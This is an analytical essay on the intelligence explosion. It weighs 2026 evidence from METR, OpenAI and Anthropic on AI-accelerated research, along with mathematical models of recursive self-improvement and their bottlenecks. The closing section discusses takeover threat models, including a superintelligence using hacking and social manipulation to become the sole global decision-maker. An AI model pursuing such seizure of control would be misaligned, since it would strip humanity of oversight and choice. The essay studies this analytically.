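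Randomised trials measure AI's effect on people's productivity more directly. In its 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, but the design worked less well because developers who expected AI to help a great deal were less willing to work without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which the gains would have been largest. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put some people off. It regards its newer estimate as a probable lower bound on the speedup.

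In results published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match. By Amdahl's law, releases would increase by roughly this much if AI made a third of the work behind each one 2.8 times as fast and did not speed up the rest.

The best outside evidence on open-ended research is a pair of case studies by Kirgis and colleagues from July 2026. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two then-unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

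This outcome can't be expressed as a multiple, because an agent that does sound engineering quickly but reaches an unacceptable conclusion has produced no research output to count. These are only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. In a contrasting example, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where the standard is lower than at a main conference.

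### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI published two accounts of AI's role in its own research, in September and November 2026, which describe very high levels of AI activity. The output AI produced for a typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

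Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. In both cases the odds of success roughly tripled in seven months, or rose by about half an order of magnitude. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents completing 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

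These rates imply a time horizon of about three hours or a little less, compared with METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The two companies' models differ, but a newer model is unlikely to have a time horizon only a quarter as long. The gap is more likely due to real research tasks being messier than METR's test tasks.

In September, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's November figures appear to contradict him, but the company warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what agents are good at and no longer giving them other tasks. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people could solve in hours or days.

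OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, a team that considered losing its agents equal to losing 40 per cent of its staff would in effect be estimating that agents multiply its output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, though, and employees might answer differently if they had to make the trade.

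OpenAI asked its staff where the main ideas behind its newest models had come from, and they mostly credited people. For GPT-6 Astra, they attributed every central idea they named to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that researchers working on the first stage of training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns how researchers come up with and develop ideas, which other measures of research speed tend to miss.

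### Anthropic's research and METR's audit

Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. AL4's share of the work rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does large parts of the work under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

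This index measures who does the work, so it doesn't translate directly into a speedup. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast if the 26 per cent took no human time and everything else went at its old pace. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller because supervision takes time.

In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. On 5 November, METR published results that made this finding look out of date. Its eleven-week investigation inside the company drew on the scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was a wider range, from 1.3 to 3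 times.

The comparison used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it again assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives a multiplier from AI of about 1.7, or just under a quarter of an order of magnitude.

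METR also said the true gain might be smaller, because the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and because progress in the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. The gain might also be larger if automating further research tasks speeds up progress again. METR found no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months but had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

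Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in the spring and an otherwise steady pace. OpenAI's equivalent figure is much lower, at 1.17 times. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's 14 for the field since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods.

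### How far to trust self-reports

Anthropic's staff estimate a much larger gain than METR does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal polls in October, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half as much a few months earlier with the previous model. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

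Earlier surveys drew similar criticism. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions. When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure for its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. There is good reason for such doubts, since the developers in METR's trial thought they were faster when they were slower.

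The 12 and the 1.9 could still both be true. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, perhaps because it consists of training runs and large experiments, the whole process would be 1.85 times as fast. These shares are invented, so the calculation shows only that large personal gains are compatible with modest gains for a company.

Counts of code also overstate the gain in research output. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Suppose a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, so that it grows with the square root of each. Eight times the code then means 2.8 times the output per researcher. If the company's progress depends equally on its researchers' output and on computing power for experiments, taking the square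 root again reduces the gain to 1.7 times. The gain would be smaller still if contributors were writing longer code for the same purpose.

METR's finding is stronger evidence than any of these because the investigators came from outside and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But the data were Anthropic's, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found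 it hard to say by how much.

Anthropic has mixed incentives here. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like the idea of research that speeds itself up, while regulators may not. In November it told the US securities regulator that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

| What people measured | Multiple | Orders of magnitude | Whose figure |
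|---|---|---|---|
| AI output per typical research employee at OpenAI | 124 | 2.1 | The company's own |
| Speed of Anthropic's test code | 52 | 1.7 | The company's own |
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | about 12 | 1.1 | Staff polls |
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 | 0.9 | The company's own |
| Coding activity | up to 2.8 | up to 0.4 | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | 1.9 | 0.3 | METR, from the company's data |
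| Research speed if the work Claude leads took no time | 1.35 | 0.1 | Calculated from Anthropic's index |
| Software releases | 1.3 | 0.1 | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Speed of developers in the 2025 trial | 0.8 | −0.1 | METR |

The multiples are smaller for measures closer to a finished result. Only the 124-fold rise is in the range Loosemore and Goertzel have in mind, and it counts what machines wrote. The best available estimate for research as a whole is still less than a third of an order of magnitude, although a year earlier the effect was probably too small to detect.

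Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. In their model, each point would have to raise productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. The 9 per cent estimate relies on engineers' self-reports, so it has the same weaknesses as those reports.

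### The mathematics of 2026

AI's results look most like a superhuman researcher's in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is whether the standard equations for flowing liquids can break down. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the equations can break down in a version of the problem where an external force acts on the fluid. Pistillo and colleagues call the result machine-verified and report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours.

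Mathematicians had not solved the problem in the 26 years, or about 228,000 hours, since the institute offered its prize. The agents solved it in 88 hours, which made them about 2,600 times as fast in calendar time. But there were 10,000 agents, so together they worked 880,000 hours, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. If the equivalent of 20 mathematicians (an invented but not absurd figure) had worked on the problem full-time since 2000, they would have put in 520 years, about as much labour as the agents needed.

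Neither comparison is quite fair. The agents could start from everything the mathematicians had learned, and the mathematicians never finished. Picking the most famous success afterwards also inflates the ratio. A proper rate would have to include the problems on which the agents made no progress.

The proof is more impressive as evidence about depth. Many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed, and making one of them faster might not have been enough, as with the relativity example. But the agents may have succeeded through persistence, by trying known methods on a scale no group of people would attempt. Mathematicians could help settle this by checking whether the proof contains ideas new to them.

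On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function can have zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven prize problems. A mathematician who wrote two papers a year would need 361 years to produce as many. But mathematicians together publish well over 100,000 papers a year, so 722 is less than three days of their output. "1,000H" could refer to one scientist or to all of them, and the difference is large here.

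The 722 manuscripts are also not yet established results. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is very reliable evidence that the conclusion follows. It doesn't confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title, or that the theorem is interesting, so people still have to read the paper. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

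Genewein and colleagues list other claims from the same year, which vary in status. They include a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers, and "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. The refutations will matter a great deal to computer science if they hold up.

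If a specialist needed two weeks to check each of the 722 manuscripts, the checking would take about 29 years of one person's work. Formal proofs reduce that work in mathematics, because a computer can check them without an experiment. Genewein and colleagues give an example from software, in which AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This kind of work is also easier to check, because programmers can test whether the translated program behaves like the original. For a proposed drug, researchers still have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

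## Whether growth could cover two to three orders of magnitude

A factor of 100 is a little under seven doublings, and a factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten. The number of transistors on the best chips has grown by more than that, doubling about 25 times between 1972 and 2022. The forecast is bold because it allows so little time. At the transistor rate, ten doublings take 20 years. To fit them into a few years or months, the doublings must be very quick from the start, or each must take less time than the one before.

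### How growth becomes hyperbolic

Suppose that a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research on its own design. Intelligence, I, then grows at a rate of kI, where k is a constant, and every doubling takes the same time. Now suppose that a machine twice as intelligent also finds each further unit of improvement twice as easy. The two effects multiply:

dI/dt = kI²

The solution is

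I(t) = I₀ / (1 − t/T)

where I₀ is the starting level and T is 1/(kI₀). Intelligence has doubled when half of T has passed, quadrupled at three quarters, and grown a thousandfold at 99.9 per cent. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth with the same first doubling would need five times T to reach a thousandfold.

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* adds a human team that keeps working at a constant rate. While the team works alone, the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. The clock starts when the machine contributes as much to its own improvement as the team does. If its capacity at that moment is 1, then after t months it is

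I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Under this formula, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months and 100 times after 17.7. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's figure of 17.9 months for a thousandfold gain, and at 18 months the formula divides by zero. Growing from 100 to 1,000 times the starting level takes about a week, whereas a single large training run today can take three months. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff, because he reserves "fast" for one that lasts minutes, hours or days.

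### Proportionality and recalcitrance

Chalmers's argument needs only exponential growth, which is slower than hyperbolic growth. His proportionality thesis is that when a system's intelligence rises by some percentage, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, it is also 10 per cent better as a designer, so its successor can gain another 10 per cent. At that rate, intelligence would pass a thousand times its starting level after 73 generations, which would take about 18 years at four generations a year, or 73 years at one.

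The thesis has to hold throughout. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were nine tenths the size of the one before (9 per cent, then 8.1), the machines would keep improving forever but never reach three times their starting level.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example covers only one moment, the start of computing, which was favourable because easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

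Bostrom uses a ratio instead:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means design effort weighted by its quality, unlike Yudkowsky's count of bits. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Growth follows the hyperbola if the machine's effort grows with its intelligence while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to that intelligence.

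Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible, but thinks the gains they would bring are too small. Engineers who had built the first working emulation of a human brain could probably improve it quickly for a while, for example by simplifying it, but Bostrom himself expects the returns to diminish. A machine could absorb the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library, and it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. Other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever insight produces superintelligence, seem to Thorstad to be restatements of the hope, with no added evidence.

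Thorstad's own case against sustained growth starts from the claim that new ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over 40 drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on farm research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so that even a better angler is left with the harder ones.

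Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since one process that resists acceleration can hold up all the others. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical limits, since denser chips run hotter and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. A new chip plant costs billions of dollars. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

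### The lesson of Moore's law

Bostrom and Thorstad both appeal to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Bostrom imagines a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as he thinks hardware and software together have done. Each unit of improvement then gets easier as capacity grows. Thorstad replies that chip makers had to increase their effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep transistor counts doubling. He concludes that each unit of improvement was getting harder, and that with the right numbers Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

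This conclusion is wrong for chips because it changes the unit. The 18-fold rise is in effort per doubling, while Bostrom measures recalcitrance per unit of improvement. A doubling in 2014 added some three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Putting the 18-fold rise into Bostrom's model changes its growth term from I² to about I^1.8, and modeled intelligence still reaches infinity at a finite date.

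Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his other objection, because the growing difficulty of chip research is not enough alone. Improvements in hardware can't sustain an explosion if useful research effort grows only with the logarithm of hardware, but on the Moore's law figures they can if it grows with the square root.

By the same figures, chip density doubled 21 or 22 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. The models of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to estimate the equivalent ratio for AI software.

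### The reply to Thorstad

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the philosophical critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which makes smaller claims about growth. They argue that the weak version is better supported, less vulnerable to the objections and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position: the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

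This is a sensible answer to someone who worries about safety, but it drops much of the claim about size, because a weak version could be true of machines that never come near 100H.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth directly, with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. In models of this kind, ideas get harder to find, and strong growth depends on whether the research workforce can expand fast enough to compensate. Drug and crop research is a poor guide to whether it can, because new drugs and crops don't add to the research workforce as better AI systems could.

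The reply is weaker on bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues' paper, which Davidson co-wrote, cites a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can in principle overcome the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate. The model gives conditions under which this would happen, but companies would have to meet them.

Few people dispute that physical constraints will eventually end the growth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Modellers use a hyperbola because it may be a good fit for part of the curve before some limit takes over. Whether the limits lie above or below a factor of 1,000 is an open question, and nobody knows the answer for software.

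How extraordinary the evidence must be depends on which quantity is claimed to grow. A thousandfold rise in effective compute over three years would continue the present trend, but the same rise in the rate of scientific discovery over that period would have no precedent.

### When research outruns its own difficulty

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it achieves the same result with half the computing power. Once AI does all the research, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many automated researchers each time efficiency doubles, and those researchers can then improve efficiency further.

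At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. The workforce is also twice as large, so the doubling takes the same time. At r = 2, cumulative research needs to rise by only 41 per cent for each doubling, and the doublings come faster and faster. Below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. If twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

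| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first | Time if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 | 2 years 4 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 3.4 | 1 year 3 months |

The first doubling time comes from Chan and colleagues, who use recent estimates that better software alone halves the computing power needed for training every 4.5 months. The row for r = 1 therefore shows the present pace continuing without acceleration, which gives a thousandfold gain in under four years.

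Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 20 years, provided the software has that much room for improvement.

The table is based on the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles useful research, which is plausible for modest numbers of copies. Kirk-Giannini defends the assumption by imagining a device that duplicates a talented researcher. The copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that hired the same number of new people would have to accept less and less talented ones. But the copies would also share the original researcher's blind spots, which makes the assumption less plausible for a laboratory with a million of them.

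### What the estimates of r rest on

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared progress in three subfields of AI with growth in research labour, which they measured by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values low enough that progress would slow down.

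A count of authors is a rough measure of labour. If it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong. Chan and colleagues also note that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on more chips. In that case, r would be lower once the stock of chips grew more slowly. They add that most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, so the true value could be higher.

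To turn r into a forecast, Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ is how strongly progress responds to more research labour, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

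The tenth doubling follows 12 days later, which puts a thousandfold gain at just under 18 months. Bostrom's model gives almost the same date, but this is a coincidence, because his model starts at half the pace and has much stronger feedback.

The value of λ, 1.40, is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord explains that the economic theory behind the equation assumes λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and take time to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. If λ were 1 but β were low enough to keep r at 1.39, a thousandfold gain would take 22 months. The forecast therefore depends on how well the data separate the benefit of more researchers from the growing difficulty of the problems, and the number of researchers and the difficulty increased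 over the same years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency, which is about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a tenfold gain in efficiency. The third is how much each point adds to research effort.

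Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent to productivity. The present figure is 9 per cent, calculated by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points that the company's models gained. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely overstated. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the return to research, since 9 per cent would be enough if that return were about 1.8.

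### Too few chips for the new researchers

Automated researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. According to Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its products. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers but not the number of chips, so each researcher would have less computing power to test ideas.

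Better software might solve the problem by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but experiments may have to grow with the models. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 per cent of the computing power of the final training run it is meant to improve. A company with OpenAI's split could then run 900 experiments per model. If it used more efficient software to train more capable models on the same chips, it could still run only 900 per model, whether it had 2,000 researchers or two million.

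*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model they largely can, so an intelligence explosion remains possible. In a second model, where experiments must keep up with the size of the best systems, they can't, and a shortage of chips limits progress. The data do not settle which model is right.

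Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and that a better workforce might improve on this, which would weaken the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in the other direction, where better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. The gains from better algorithms alone would then run out until the company bought more chips.

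Sales of AI could pay for those chips. Higher revenue buys more computing power, which makes better AI, which brings in more revenue. This loop can accelerate progress even if the software loop can't, but it is slower because it depends on construction and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

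### The time it takes to build a successor

Ord objects that these equations let every small improvement contribute to the next immediately, whereas a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, intelligence can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many generations fit into that time, and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings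 would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

This is a strong objection to growth reaching infinity but a weak one to growth by a factor of 1,000. In a stepwise version of the hyperbolic rule, each generation adds the square of its predecessor's level, so a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. That is more than a thousandfold increase in four generations, or in one year if each generation takes three months. Ord himself regards growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as the normal case.

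The delay matters more in less explosive models. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, the last of the ten doublings takes 12 days. If each doubling required a new training run and so took at least three months, the thousandfold gain would take 32 months instead of 18.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the self-improvement loop like an epidemic, using a reproduction number. The number compares how much a gain in capability adds to later research with how much harder that research has become. If it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the gain's effects die away. In the basic model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing the number. If the number is 1.5, an extra gain can't grow by more than half in each cycle, however much money is spent, so making it grow faster requires shorter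 cycles or stronger feedback.

Burtsev also shows that an explosion can end without outside interference. As research approaches the limits of its current methods, the reproduction number falls below 1 until somebody finds a new approach. Companies can also sustain a loop together that none of them could sustain alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry.

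### Twenty million researchers at once

Parallel work has limits too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more of it than today's. They divide the ten trillion tokens the company could generate in a day by the 500,000 a model uses on a task of about one working day. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so 20 million would be roughly a ten-thousandfold increase.

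With λ at 1.40, a workforce 10,000 times as large would make progress 400,000 times as fast, and software efficiency would double every 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues, who start their forecast from today's pace, do not predict this. They warn that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year. The calculation shows that the formula can fail badly outside that range.

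The economist Philip Trammell, who works with Stanford and Epoch AI, examined these limits in *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If an improvement takes ten two-week experiments, each designed from the results of the last, it takes 20 weeks with ten researchers or ten million. A larger workforce could pursue more improvements at once, or look for a way to skip some of the experiments, but adding researchers would not by itself shorten the sequence.

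### What a thousandfold gain in software would buy

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years' progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years' progress into the same period. A year of progress is roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute, so three years is a factor of about 1,000 and ten years a factor of about ten billion.

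Other forecasters were more cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

A thousandfold gain in effective compute is not a thousandfold gain in intelligence. At 15 points for each tenfold gain, it adds 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 41 points higher than GPT-4. An explosion of the size that Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not would therefore produce, within a year, slightly more progress than occurred from March 2023 to September 2026. That would be extremely disruptive, but anyone who calls the result "1,000H" would have to explain why a similar gain did not make GPT-6 Astra a thousand times as intelligent as GPT-4.

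A company could instead use a thousandfold cut in running costs to run 1,000 times as many copies. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because it makes AI labour abundant without making any system more intelligent. He regards models of a labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best plan would presumably be to increase both the number of copies and their intelligence.

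Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that one more index point is worth about as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At that rate, 45 points are worth between 850 and 700,000 times as many copies. The low end is close to the simple assumption in Chan and colleagues' model that a thousandfold gain in training efficiency acts like a thousandfold increase in researchers. The high end would make the feedback much stronger. This estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models, so applying it to 45 points is a long extrapolation.

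The gain could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration in AI is more likely to be limited to the abilities that improve algorithms than to extend to those that matter to the wider economy. Even within AI research, one part of the work can limit the overall gain. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times as efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, so a company that reported a thousandfold gain would be describing only one of the two processes. There may be another spurt if progress then shifts to the other process.

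Loosemore and Goertzel measured 100H and 1,000H by the rate of discovery, which is the most demanding test of the growth models. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, software has improved about 370-fold by the time AI research is ten times as fast, because the remaining problems are harder. Making research 100 times as fast would require about a 130,000-fold improvement in software, and making it 1,000 times as fast would require about a 50-million-fold improvement.

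In theory, the equation reaches both gains within 19 months. By then, software quality would be doubling every day and a half in the first case and every three or four hours in the second, so the model would have stopped applying long before if there were any minimum generation time. The gains could still come more slowly if the software has enough room for improvement. But a 50-million-fold gain would require almost three improvements as large as the 700-fold cut in GPT-2's training time, which took seven years, each building on the last.

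## From an intelligence gap to control over the future

Intelligence alone would not put a machine at 1,000H in charge of anything. Thorstad asks people who credit such machines with "impressive and godlike powers" to explain where the powers would come from. In Bostrom's explanation, superintelligence takes anywhere from minutes to years to emerge, and the project that builds it gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The machine then uses "cognitive superpowers", such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation, to become the only decision-maker at the global level.

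This argument works only if one AI system is ahead of other AI systems as well as people. If five rival companies each had a machine at 1,000H, no machine could dictate to the other four, though people might still have little say in what the five did. AI Impacts suggests that one party would arguably need a large discontinuity in progress to gain a decisive advantage. Thorstad notes that slower progress would give competitors and governments more time to respond.

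Thorstad thinks that people who leave superpowers out of the argument have even more to prove. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, relied in 2021 on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The comparison is fair for extinction, but taking control requires much less destruction, since soldiers have seized countries in a day with a few tanks and a radio station while leaving nearly everyone alive.

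### The argument from human evolution

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. There are more than 25,000 people for every chimpanzee, and whether chimpanzees survive depends largely on what people do with their forests. A modest biological difference accompanied a vast difference in power, and a similar step from humans to machines might also be accompanied by one.

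If the argument works, it makes a thousandfold gap look overwhelming, but it also suggests that a factor of three could be enough.

One objection is that human success came mostly from culture and numbers. About 12,000 years ago, a few million people with brains like ours lived by hunting and gathering. The population has since grown more than a thousandfold without any comparable change in the brain. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but died out. AI Impacts therefore doubts that humans owe their success to far greater individual intelligence. Innovations such as language may instead have made groups far more intelligent.

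In a 2007 experiment that supports this, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at communicating and learning from others. That difference must still have a biological cause, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk. A small change in the brain may have let each generation build on what the last one knew, and human power then grew as knowledge accumulated.

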